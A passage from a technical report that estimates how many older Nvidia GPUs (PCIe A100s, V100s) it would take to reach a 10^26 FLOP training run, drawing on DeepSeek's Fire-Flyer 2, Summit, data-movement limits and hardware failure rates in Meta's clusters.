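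We can infer little about large models from that result. The weights of the example model with 0.91 trillion parameters take up 1.8 TB, and a server with one 200 Gb/s network card needs at least 73 seconds to receive them. Sharded training would require this transfer twice per step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass (own calculation). A large model therefore needs pipeline parallelism on a network this slow.

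### How well language models scaled

An and colleagues timed two language models on increasing numbers of GPUs while keeping the amount of text per step constant. LLaMA-13B, a model from Meta, uses all of its 13 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeekMoE-16B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters per token. The last two columns are this report's calculations from the step times, using the 6ND rule for utilisation.

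| Model | GPUs | Seconds per step | Efficiency compared with the smallest test | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 64 | 64.1 | 100% | 51% |
| LLaMA-13B | 512 | 9.7 | 82% | 42% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 40 | 79.6 | 100% | 32% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 320 | 10.7 | 93% | 30% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 640 | 6.5 | 76% | 24% |

The paper gives 91% efficiency for LLaMA-13B on 512 GPUs, but its step times imply 82%. Utilisation of 42% is still respectable. It is higher than the figure in the GPT-4 leak, although LLaMA-13B is a far smaller model and ran on far fewer chips.

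Some of the lost efficiency came from idle time in the pipeline rather than from the links. In a simple pipeline with p stages that processes m passages of text per step, the chips are idle for a share (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time. LLaMA-13B ran in four stages, and each replica had 256 passages per step on 64 GPUs but only 32 on 512 GPUs. If passages went through one at a time, idle time rose from about 1% to 9%, which explains a little under half of the lost efficiency (own calculation). Processing more text per step would have recovered some of that loss.

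The largest language-model test used 640 GPUs and the largest test of HFReduce used 1,440, far fewer than the cluster's 10,000. These tests support the claim that cheap links reduce speed by a modest factor at hundreds of chips, but the claim is an extrapolation for all 10,000 chips working on one model.

### Why DeepSeek changed the design

High-Flyer initially left out NVLink to save money and avoid a source of faults, but kept the option of adding it later. When language models became the priority, the engineers fitted NVLink bridges, small connectors that join two PCIe cards at 600 GB/s. The bridges make tensor parallelism practical within a pair. They also raised HFReduce's speed above 10 GB/s, because each pair can add its gradients before passing them to the CPU. However, NVLink faults made up 43% of the GPU errors in a year's records.

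Mixture-of-experts models put more strain on the network. Their "experts" are separate blocks of parameters, usually spread over many servers, and every token must be sent to its chosen experts and back at each layer. For example, training a model with 37 billion active parameters and 58 expert layers would make a server send about 13 MB per token if the model represented each token as 7,200 numbers and sent it to four other servers per layer. If each of the server's A100s ran at 100 TFLOP/s, it would process 3,600 tokens a second and have to send 48 GB/s. That is about twice what one 200 Gb/s card can carry, so the card would roughly halve the server's speed (own calculation).

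DeepSeek therefore planned one network card per GPU for its next generation of PCIe servers. It also considered cheaper Ethernet-based switches, arranged as four parallel networks that could serve up to 32,768 GPUs.

An and colleagues say Fire-Flyer 2 supported the training of several DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-V2. "Supported" could cover experiments as well as final training runs, so it is unclear how much of each model's training happened there. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports using an A100 cluster, with NVLink bridges between pairs of GPUs, and an H800 cluster. The H800 is the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower NVLink. The largest DeepSeek-Coder model has 33 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/250 of 10^26 (own calculation).

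DeepSeek trained V3, its best-known model of that period, on a different cluster from Fire-Flyer 2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, with NVLink joining all eight GPUs in each server. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers at a time, split the layers into a 16-stage pipeline, and did not use tensor parallelism. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the H800 clusters on which DeepSeek runs the finished model have 80 GB per GPU and 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, twice the memory and network-card speed of Fire-Flyer 2. Still, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) presents the model as a continuation of Fire-Flyer's approach, which was to design software and hardware together to save money.

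DeepSeek's models have since grown but remain well below 10^26 FLOP. The larger V4 model, one of the strongest open models of early 2026, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster from 2021, ran at the 24% utilisation of the 640-GPU test, it could perform that many operations in about five months (own calculation), though traffic between experts would probably make the run slower.

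### From 10,000 chips to 100,000

Fire-Flyer 2 alone would need three to four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Doing it in 90 days would take 103,000 A100s in DGX servers at 40% utilisation. It would take about 124,000 PCIe cards if they reach 83% of that performance, or 170,000 at the 24% utilisation of the mixture-of-experts test. At Fire-Flyer 2's cost per chip, even 170,000 PCIe cards would cost about 17% less than the 103,000 A100s in DGX servers (own calculations). Slower chips and links therefore do not rule out a run of this scale, provided that utilisation stays near these levels.

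HFReduce should scale well to larger clusters, because each server sends and receives the same amount of data regardless of the number of servers, and having ten times as many servers adds only three or four levels to the tree.

The two-zone network is harder to enlarge. At 600 servers per zone, 100,000 GPUs would fill 21 zones. When a job spans both zones of Fire-Flyer 2, the scheduler lets only one pair of servers communicate between them. For the example model, a single 200 Gb/s link would take 73 seconds to carry one set of gradients, so each zone would need at least ten links in parallel to finish within 7.6 seconds. The alternative is a third layer of switches. With the 40-port switches that High-Flyer used, three layers can connect at most 16,000 servers, enough for the 12,500 GPU servers and some storage. Such a network, scaled up from the DGX design, would need about 1,650 switches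 but still cost only about 4% as much as the servers (own calculations). The operators would also have to retune it. Fire-Flyer 2 sends training and storage traffic over the same network, and its engineers switched off the standard congestion control because no setting suited both.

The length of the pipeline is a more serious difficulty. NVLink bridges join only two cards, so a model that needs 180 cards per replica would run in about 90 stages. In a simple pipeline, keeping idle time to 10% takes about nine passages per stage. Across 100,000 cards in pairs, that comes to 450,000 passages, or 1.8 billion tokens per step, over 100 times the 16 million in the example. Groups of eight cards would need a quarter as many tokens. Each group would also hold about five layers, so engineers could cut the idle time further by giving it several separate slices of the model. With 116 layers spread over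 90 stages, each pair would hold only one or two layers, which leaves almost no room to do this (own calculations).

A fleet of PCIe A100s would therefore need better links to train a model of this size efficiently. If each GPU had its own network card, a mixture-of-experts model could spread its experts over many servers and use a shorter pipeline, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Judging by the DGX network's cost, connecting these cards would raise Fire-Flyer 2's total cost from 11,600 to roughly 15,000 units, not counting the extra cards or servers with room for them. That is still about a third less than the DGX cluster's cost (own calculation).

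## V100 supercomputers and the limit set by moving data

The V100 came out three years before the A100 and has 40% of its peak throughput, but OpenAI and Nvidia used it to train some of the first very large language models. These runs give an idea of how well V100s work together. None of them used close to 10^26 FLOP, so the case for larger fleets relies on a theoretical model of how fast data can move between chips.

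### GPT-3 and Megatron-LM

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a Microsoft data centre in 2020. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts the run at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 14.8 days on 10,000 V100s, based on OpenAI's measurements. Each chip averaged 24.6 TFLOP/s, about 20% of its peak. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 318 times larger. At the same speed per chip, finishing it in 90 days would take about 523,000 V100s, twice as many as would be needed at 40% utilisation, and about 410 GWh of electricity (own calculations).

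A year earlier, Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019, *Megatron-LM*). It split each layer over eight GPUs with tensor parallelism and ran 64 replicas of the model in parallel. A single V100 training a smaller model sustained 39 TFLOP/s, or 30% of its peak. The 512 chips together sustained 15,100 TFLOP/s, so each ran at 76% of the single-chip speed on average. These figures probably include operations that the chips repeated to save memory. The reported training time implies only about 15% utilisation under the 6ND rule (own calculation).

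Software has improved a lot since then. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports 52% of peak speed with a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 newer GPUs, using a combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. V100s could use the same methods, so GPT-3's 20% is probably a low estimate of what they can do. Still, neither of these V100 runs came near the 40% assumed in the earlier chip counts.

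### Summit

The largest public collection of V100s was Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that ranked as the world's fastest from 2018 to 2020. It had 27,648 V100s, six to a server. At 40% utilisation, Summit would have needed about 2.3 years to perform 10^26 FLOP and 23 years to perform 10^27. At 20%, the utilisation in GPT-3's training, 10^26 FLOP would have taken 4.6 years (own calculations).

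Laanait, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems*, used nearly the whole machine for a single training job. They trained an image model on 27,600 V100s to work out the atomic structure of materials from electron microscope data. The chips averaged their gradients after every step and sustained 1.54 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 45% of their combined peak. At first, training was limited by one process having to collect messages from all the others about which gradients were ready. The researchers replaced these messages with a short string of bits that all the processes combined in one operation, and grouped the gradients into larger messages. Efficiency on the full machine was then 93% of that in a small test.

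The model had only 220 million parameters, and the runs lasted at most 2,000 steps, but the test is still informative about data parallelism. Each V100 performed about 234,000 operations for every gradient value it exchanged. For the example language model of 0.91 trillion parameters, trained on 257,000 V100s, the figure would be about 170,000, so averaging its gradients would be only somewhat harder (own calculation). The test involved no tensor or pipeline parallelism, because each V100 held the whole image model.

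Language models were harder to spread over Summit. *RedPajama* (2024) describes training a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,072 of Summit's V100s, using about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Each copy of the model ran on 24 chips in a 12-stage pipeline. With 4 million tokens per step, the engineers could not use more chips efficiently, and with more tokens per step the model would have learned less from each token. If passages were 2,048 tokens long, each copy processed only 16 of them per step, and the chips in a simple pipeline would have been idle about 41% of the time (own calculation).

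Oak Ridge shut Summit down in November 2024. Sierra, a similar V100 machine that the US government uses for nuclear weapons simulations, still ranked 20th among the world's supercomputers in June 2025. V100s are also disappearing from the cloud. Microsoft scheduled its V100-based NCv3 servers for retirement by the end of September 2025.

### Float16, small memories and old software

Most developers now train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that the V100 does not support. Nvidia introduced it with the A100's generation, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024). The V100 has only the older format, float16. The difference is in how many bits each format uses for the exponent, which sets the scale of a number. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) gives the ranges:

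| Format | Exponent bits | Smallest positive value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 | about 6 × 10^-8 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | about 10^-38 | about 3 × 10^38 |

Many gradients are so small that float16 would round them to zero. Engineers prevent this with loss scaling. Before the backward pass, they multiply the loss (the measure of the model's error) by a large factor, which multiplies every gradient by the same amount. They then divide the gradients by that factor before updating the weights. If a gradient becomes too large for float16, the software skips the update and lowers the factor. After many steps without overflow, it raises the factor. In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), models on V100s failed to train properly without this procedure.

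Loss scaling does not always work for large models. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that trial runs of a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s diverged: the error rose and did not recover. The engineers blamed float16 and trained the final model in bfloat16 on A100s. Meta finished training a 175-billion-parameter model in float16 on 992 A100s, but *OPT* (2022) reports that the run diverged repeatedly, and that this tended to happen when the scaling factor had dropped. The engineers recovered by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, which is the size of each update.

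The RedPajama engineers also lowered the learning rate. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below Meta's Llama-7B on one set of benchmarks. They suspected that float16 was partly responsible, although their training data was different too. GPT-3 shows that float16 can work at 175 billion parameters. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) lists GPT-3 among the models trained in bfloat16, but this must be a mistake if GPT-3 was trained on V100s. The example model for 10^26 FLOP is five times larger than GPT-3, so training it in float16 would be a real risk.

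Engineers could do the most sensitive calculations in 32 bits, as *ProtTrans* (2020) did when a protein model became unstable on Summit. This is slow on a V100, whose speed drops from 125 to 15.6 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Moving 5% of the arithmetic to 32 bits would make the run about 35% longer (own calculation).

Limited memory is another handicap of the V100, which has either 16 or 32 GB. The image model on Summit needed so much memory that each 16 GB chip could process only one example at a time. One replica of the example language model would fill about 910 of the 16 GB chips, twice as many as with 32 GB chips.

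Software support for the V100 is also ending. Nvidia dropped it from version 13 of CUDA, its programming platform, in 2025. FlashAttention-2, a widely used program that speeds up part of a language model's calculations, has never supported the V100. Owners can keep running older software, but would have to adapt newer training code. On Summit, the RedPajama engineers also had to rebuild PyTorch, the standard training software, from its source code because the machine had IBM processors.

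### When links starve the chips

These handicaps make a V100 run slower and riskier, but a large enough fleet could make up for the lost speed if the links between its chips could carry data fast enough. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how large a three-month run can get before the chips spend too much time waiting for data. As a developer adds chips, each one gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication, and the arithmetic in each piece shrinks faster than the amount of data that has to be moved for it.

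Their formula treats a server with eight GPUs as one large chip, because the links between servers are the tightest constraint. Suppose each server holds a square tile of a layer's weights, with d' rows and d' columns, and processes b' tokens at a time. In their simplified model, a layer consists of two large multiplications. The forward and backward passes through it take 6d'²b' multiply-adds per server. The server also has to combine partial results with other servers four times, and receives 8d'b' numbers in the process. Arithmetic and traffic take equally long when

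6d'²b' ÷ C = 8d'b' ÷ B, which gives d' = 4C ÷ 3B

C is the server's speed in multiply-adds per second (each counts as 2 FLOP), and B is the number of 16-bit values it can receive per second. Doubling d' quadruples the arithmetic but doubles the traffic, so the server has to wait for the network only when the tile is smaller than this minimum. Nvidia's DGX-1 server, with eight V100s, can perform 5 × 10^14 multiply-adds and receive 2.5 × 10^10 values per second, so its smallest efficient tile is about 26,700 on each side.

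The memory inside the server sets a minimum for b'. For each group of tokens, the server reads a running total of the gradient for every weight in its tile, adds to it and writes it back. If a V100 server processes fewer than 278 tokens at a time, reading and writing these totals takes longer than the arithmetic.

Together, these minimums limit how many servers can usefully work on one model. If a model has N parameters and L layers, each step processes b tokens, and every layer is a separate pipeline stage, the maximum is

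servers = b × N ÷ (4 × L × d'² × b')

The compute that these servers perform in the available time, t, must also match what a model of that size needs, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put at 20 tokens per parameter. Solving the two conditions together and substituting for d' and b' shows how the largest efficient run depends on the hardware:

largest efficient run ∝ b² × t² × B⁴ × M² ÷ (L² × C⁴)

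M is the server's memory bandwidth. The limit grows with the fourth power of the network speed, B, for two reasons. First, doubling B halves d', so each tile has a quarter of the area and four times as many servers can share a model of a given size. Second, the number of servers that can share a model grows in proportion to its size, while the compute needed to train it grows with the square of its size. Servers and compute therefore balance at a model four times as large, trained on 16 times as many servers with 16 times the compute. Doubling the number of tokens per step only doubles the number of servers that can share a given model, so it raises the limit fourfold.

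Faster chips lower the limit if their links and memory do not speed up as much. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives this as the reason the H100's limit is slightly below the A100's.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also ran a fuller simulation that accounts for delays and the levels of memory inside a chip and searches for the best combination of parallelism methods. They set the limit at the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The table gives their results, in FLOP, for three-month runs. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

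| Chips in the server | Smallest efficient tile (d') | Fewest tokens at a time (b') | Limit from the formula | Simulated limit, dense model | Simulated limit, mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 26,700 | 278 | 1 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 16,700 | 401 | 3 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 26,400 | 591 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |

According to this model, the links in a well-built V100 data centre do not prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is one-thirtieth of the simulated limit for a dense model. A run of 10^27 FLOP is a third of the simulated limit and about equal to the limit from the formula, so it may be barely feasible. Both runs are well within the limits for A100s.

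The limit is relative to one GPU's sustained speed, so a fleet at the limit may still run below 40% utilisation. If a single V100 sustains 30% of its peak, as in Nvidia's test, the fleet would run at 24%. At that rate, performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 429,000 V100s (own calculation).

### How far to trust the model

No known run has tested these limits. The largest run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one-fortieth of the limit for H100s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their formula to be accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, because small errors in its inputs are squared or raised to the fourth power.

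An error of that size would matter less than its size suggests, because a run above the limit slows down gradually. They estimate that utilisation then typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. If the V100's true limit were 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times lower than simulated, a run of 10^26 would lose about another fifth to a quarter of its utilisation, and a run of 10^27 about half (own calculation). Only at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP would the delay in each exchange make it impossible to finish in three months with any number of chips.

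The simulation assumes that batch size can grow with the size of the run, from 4 million tokens per step for GPT-3 to about 11 million at 10^26 FLOP. If it had to stay at 4 million, the V100's limit would drop to roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP (own calculations). Later evidence suggests that batches can be larger. Epoch AI cites a 2024 rule by Zhang and colleagues that gives about 30 million tokens per step for a run on 18 trillion tokens (own calculation). Under that rule, the limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

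However, the formula's limit is inversely proportional to the number of tokens per parameter, so a ratio like Llama 3.1 405B's would roughly halve the limit (own calculation).

High-Flyer's PCIe A100s would need very long pipelines for a model of this size, and simple pipelines of that length leave GPUs idle for a lot of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a schedule that fills the idle time by postponing part of the backward pass, which requires about two pieces of text per pipeline stage. If 257,000 V100s trained the example model with one server for each of its 116 layers, each replica would get about 58,000 tokens per step, cut into some 230 pieces of 250 tokens. These pieces are slightly below the minimum of 278 tokens and far shorter than a 4,096-token passage. Splitting each layer over four servers, about the most that the smallest efficient tile allows, would raise the pieces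 to 1,000 tokens (own calculations).

Short pieces also cause difficulty because a language model compares each token with earlier ones in the same passage, so later pieces need results from earlier ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model leaves this step out, which they acknowledge makes their results optimistic. They also assume that a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only one expert per layer and that all experts get equal work. Models such as DeepSeek-V3 send each token to several experts, which creates more traffic.

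The simulation assumes that a large fleet has enough memory to keep all its activations, which seems reasonable for V100s with 32 GB. With one server per layer, each server has 256 GB. It needs about 126 GB for its share of the training state and about 50 GB for activations, at a standard estimate of 34 bytes for each number that represents a token. Servers with 16 GB V100s would have only 128 GB, so engineers would have to split the high-precision weights and running averages across replicas to make room (own calculations).

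The simulated data centre uses InfiniBand throughout, with the same speed between any two servers. A DGX-1 can send and receive 50 GB/s over it. Summit's servers had a slower connection, at 23 GB/s for six V100s, according to *Highly-scalable, physics-informed GANs for learning solutions of stochastic PDEs* (2019). For Summit's servers, the formula gives a limit of only about 1 × 10^26 FLOP for a three-month run (own calculation). A fleet built like Summit but large enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in that time would therefore be about as large as it could be and still run efficiently.

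Summit itself was much smaller and would have had more time per step. The limit grows with the square of the run's length, so it is about 16 times higher for a year-long run than for a three-month one. A longer run can therefore help a developer with slow links, both by needing fewer chips and by putting less demand on the network.

The formula stops working when links are very slow. Each Fire-Flyer 2 server has only one 200 Gb/s network card. At that speed, the smallest efficient tile would be 133,000 on each side, larger than any table of weights in the example model (own calculation). Engineers would instead keep each layer within one server and use only pipeline and data parallelism between servers.

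Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that no chip fails, though they describe failures as "nontrivial but likely manageable" in clusters of a million GPUs or more. During BLOOM's training, one or two of its 384 A100s failed each week. At that rate, a fleet of 257,000 V100s would lose a chip about every ten minutes (own calculation).

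## Meta's A100 clusters and how often large fleets break down

The 384 A100s that trained BLOOM are a small sample. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports failures across about 24,000 A100s in two Meta clusters. Its 11 months of records cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million A100-hours, about two-thirds of what a run of 10^26 FLOP would take on A100s at 40% utilisation.

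### Two clusters of A100s

The larger cluster, RSC-1, has about 16,000 A100s and trains many kinds of models, including large language models. RSC-2 has about 8,000 and mostly runs vision research. Both use Nvidia DGX servers with eight 80 GB A100s each, connected by an InfiniBand network. Many researchers share the clusters. Over 90% of jobs need less than one full server, and the largest use about 4,000 chips. Software checks each server every five minutes. If it finds a serious fault, it removes the server and restarts the job elsewhere.

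Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of RSC-1's jobs, but those jobs took up 18.7% of the running time, because a large job stops when any of its chips does. The most common causes that Meta could identify were InfiniBand links, connections to shared storage, GPU memory and PCIe faults. The mix changed over time, with a driver bug causing most failures in late 2023 and a few servers with bad network links pushing up the rate in the summer of 2024. RSC-1's 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days.

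A small number of servers caused many of the job failures. Meta's engineers looked for "lemons", servers that kept crashing jobs despite passing the standard checks. They found 40 across the two clusters, and removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. A fleet of used servers might contain more lemons, but its operators could find them the same way.

### Failure rates at 100,000 chips

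Kokolis and colleagues report a mean time to failure of 47.7 days for jobs on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024. They project 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes, for 131,072. The projections follow from a simple rule:

mean time to failure = 1 ÷ (N × r)

A fleet of N servers that each fail r times per day has a failure every 1/(Nr) days on average. Meta's RSC-1 cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, or one per chip every 3.4 years. At that rate, a fleet of 103,000 A100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, would have a failure every 17 minutes. If their servers were as reliable as Meta's, an equivalent fleet of 257,000 V100s would have a failure every 7 minutes, and one of 195,000 RTX 4090s every 9 minutes (own calculations).

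The paper's measurements and projections do not quite agree. At 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, a job on 1,024 GPUs should run for 29 hours between failures, but the paper reports 7.9. For jobs on about 4,000 GPUs, it reports about 10 hours, while the same failure rate predicts 7. The 7.9-hour figure may therefore be a mistake, or jobs of that size may have failed unusually often by chance. If it is the true rate, a job on 103,000 A100s would fail about every 5 minutes (own calculations).

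Other records suggest 6.5 is a high rate. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, apparently H100s. The table converts these records to the same unit and applies each rate to the two fleets (own calculations, assuming eight chips per server).

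| Cluster or run | Failures per 1,000 server-days | Time between failures, 103,000 chips | Time between failures, 257,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's RSC-1, A100s | 6.5 | 17 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Meta's RSC-2, A100s | 2.34 | 48 minutes | 19 minutes |
| BLOOM, 384 A100s | 3 to 6 | 19 to 38 minutes | 8 to 15 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 H100s | 3.8 | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Meta's later run, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 49 minutes | 19 minutes |

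Even at the lowest failure rate, a fleet of this size would have dozens of failures a day. If the two chips were equally reliable, 103,000 A100s would have about three times as many failures per day as the 32,500 H100s that could do the same work.

### How much time the failures cost

Kokolis and colleagues give a formula for the productive share of a run, meaning the share of elapsed time in which it makes lasting progress. For a job that does not have to queue for servers, it is:

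productive share ≈ (1 − N × r × (u + Δ/2)) ÷ (1 + w/Δ)

Here u is the time a restart takes, Δ is the time between checkpoints, and w is how long training pauses to save each one. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it costs the restart plus half an interval of lost work. The lower part of the formula accounts for the pauses. Saving more often loses less work per failure but adds pauses, and the best interval is about:

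Δ = √(2w ÷ (N × r))

Jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 of RSC-1's GPUs were productive about 90% of the time, assuming each restart and checkpoint took five minutes. With the same delays, the formula predicts that 103,000 A100s would be productive only 24% of the time. This rises to 60% if each checkpoint pauses training for ten seconds, and to 82% if each restart also takes only one minute (own calculations).

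The formula is reliable only when a failure costs much less time than the fleet usually runs between failures. It charges the full cost of every failure, including one that strikes while the job is still restarting from the previous failure. A standard model from supercomputing handles this better. If failures are random and M is the mean time between them, the expected time to complete one checkpoint interval of work is:

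M × e^(u/M) × (e^(Δ/M) − 1)

Dividing Δ by this time gives the productive share. The next table compares the two methods at RSC-1's failure rate, ignoring the pauses for checkpoints (own calculations). A loss of 7.5 minutes per failure means a five-minute restart and a checkpoint every five minutes. A loss of one minute means a 30-second restart and a checkpoint every minute.

| Fleet | Time between failures | 7.5 minutes per failure, Meta's formula | 7.5 minutes, fuller model | 1 minute per failure, Meta's formula | 1 minute, fuller model |
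|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 A100s | 108 minutes | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| 103,000 A100s | 17 minutes | 56% | 64% | 94% | 94% |
| 257,000 V100s | 7 minutes | Below zero | 33% | 85% | 86% |

If recovery is slow, adding chips eventually reduces a fleet's total output. At 7.5 minutes per failure, output in the fuller model peaks at about 228,000 A100s, which would be productive 37% of the time and do as much work as 85,000 chips that never failed. The 90-day run needs the work of 103,000 such chips, so no number of A100s could finish it on time without faster recovery. A 180-day run would still be possible, with about 69,000 A100s instead of the 51,500 it would need without failures (own calculations). A longer run with fewer chips therefore loses a smaller share of its time to failures, and it also demands less of the network.

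Both methods also assume that failures are independent and occur at a steady rate. At the rate in RSC-1's worst month, a fleet of 103,000 A100s would stop every 6 minutes (own calculation). Larger fleets fail more often and also take longer to recover each time. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting the GPUs after a failure took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

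### Whether older chips fail more often

A chip could be less reliable because its design is older or because it has worn out. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It compares 448 A100s over the 895 days to March 2025 with 608 H100s over 146 days.

The A100 servers logged a serious error every 154 hours on average, and the H100 servers every 292 hours. This gap may overstate the difference in reliability, because about 60% of the A100 errors were faulty memory accesses, which bugs in users' programs can also cause. The A100s also had many faults in NVLink and in the small processor that manages the GPU, while the H100s had almost none. However, each H100 had an uncorrectable memory error every 89,000 hours on average, compared with every 283,000 hours for an A100, partly because an H100 has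 2.4 times as much memory. Delta's H100s share a module with an Nvidia CPU, so ordinary H100 servers may behave differently.

In Meta's data, failure rates seem to depend less on the chips' design than on how the operator uses and maintains them. RSC-1 failed 2.8 times as often as RSC-2, although both use the same type of server, and Kokolis and colleagues suspect that RSC-1's workloads put more strain on the GPUs. The failure rates of the two H100 runs fall between those of the two A100 clusters.

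Engineers often expect hardware failures to follow a "bathtub curve", in which failures are frequent at first, rare for years, and then frequent again as parts wear out. Delta's A100s showed the first two phases. The time between errors across the cluster rose from 0.15 hours during testing to 1.4 hours in normal operation, with no clear trend after that. The operators replaced four A100s in the 895 days. At that rate, a fleet of 103,000 would lose about 90 chips during a 90-day run (own calculation).

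High-Flyer's records for Fire-Flyer 2 are consistent with this. They list 247 uncorrectable memory errors in a year, or one per 355,000 chip-hours (own calculation), a slightly lower rate than Delta's. Those chips were about three years old.

These results cannot rule out wear in older chips. The first V100s were nine years old by late 2026, much older than the A100s in these studies. Delta's A100s were also under less strain than they would have been in a long training run, because they averaged 51% utilisation and water cooling kept them at about 40 °C.

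The V100 also handles memory errors less well than the A100. According to Cui and colleagues, an uncorrectable error on a chip of the V100's generation stopped the job at once and forced a reset. The A100 can often isolate the fault, though the affected job usually still fails. It can also replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spares, while earlier chips could only retire 64 faulty pages.

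More memory errors would make the V100 fleet fail more often, but they would not cause most of its failures. If V100s had uncorrectable memory errors as often as Delta's A100s, a fleet of 257,000 would have one about every 66 minutes, compared with a failure of some kind every 7 minutes. With five times as many memory errors, the fleet would fail about every 5 minutes (own calculations).

### Errors that nobody notices

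A chip can also return a wrong number without crashing, which leaves operators with no obvious sign of a fault. Engineers call this silent data corruption. High-Flyer found errors in calculations and in GPU memory that the memory's error correction had missed. Some made the gradients or the model's error jump, and some stopped the model from learning. Its engineers now test every server weekly by checking each byte of GPU memory and running large matrix multiplications.

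Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job to silent corruption or invalid numbers. They traced all 37 to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Meta's engineers now look for such servers by repeating the same training steps on one machine, with settings that should produce identical results, and comparing the saved states.

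If the same share of servers were faulty, a fleet of 103,000 A100s would have about 23 faulty servers and a fleet of 257,000 V100s about 56 (own calculation). Operators could test for these before the run, but some faults appear only occasionally or develop later. One undetected faulty server can damage the whole model, because the replicas average their gradients at every step. Operators would then have to go back to a checkpoint from before the corruption, so they need to keep old checkpoints as well as the latest one.

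Kokolis and colleagues did not study silent errors, but they say users of Meta's A100 clusters rarely complained about them. Silent errors are far more likely to affect a run that uses every chip in a fleet for months than the small jobs that filled those clusters, and the risk is higher still if the chips lack error-correcting memory.

### Faster checkpoints and spare servers

ByteDance's production run on A100-class chips needed up to 25 minutes to find a fault and make up the lost work. That was acceptable with 10,000 GPUs, but at RSC-1's failure rate, 103,000 A100s would have a failure every 17 minutes, before the last one had been made up for in the slowest cases.

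Saving checkpoints is the easiest part to speed up. Fire-Flyer 2 copies the training state from the GPUs to the servers' main memory, then writes it to storage while training continues. It saves every five minutes, and each save takes a few seconds, so a failure loses at most five minutes of work. High-Flyer built this system with A100s and its own storage software, so fast checkpointing does not require newer GPUs.

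Restarts can also be much faster. In Salpekar and colleagues' tests, finding replacement GPUs through Meta's normal scheduler took up to five minutes, but keeping some on standby removed most of that delay. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a similar approach that uses "warm" backup machines and checkpoints designed around the kinds of faults that occur. ByteDance also automates the search for faulty machines. Meta's tool for this takes under five seconds, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately triggered failures.

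Some delays are harder to remove. After a restart on Meta's largest cluster, the first training step took several minutes because each server had to prepare its data and compile code again. A normal step took about 20 seconds. Even after much work on these problems, restarting a job on 98,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes.

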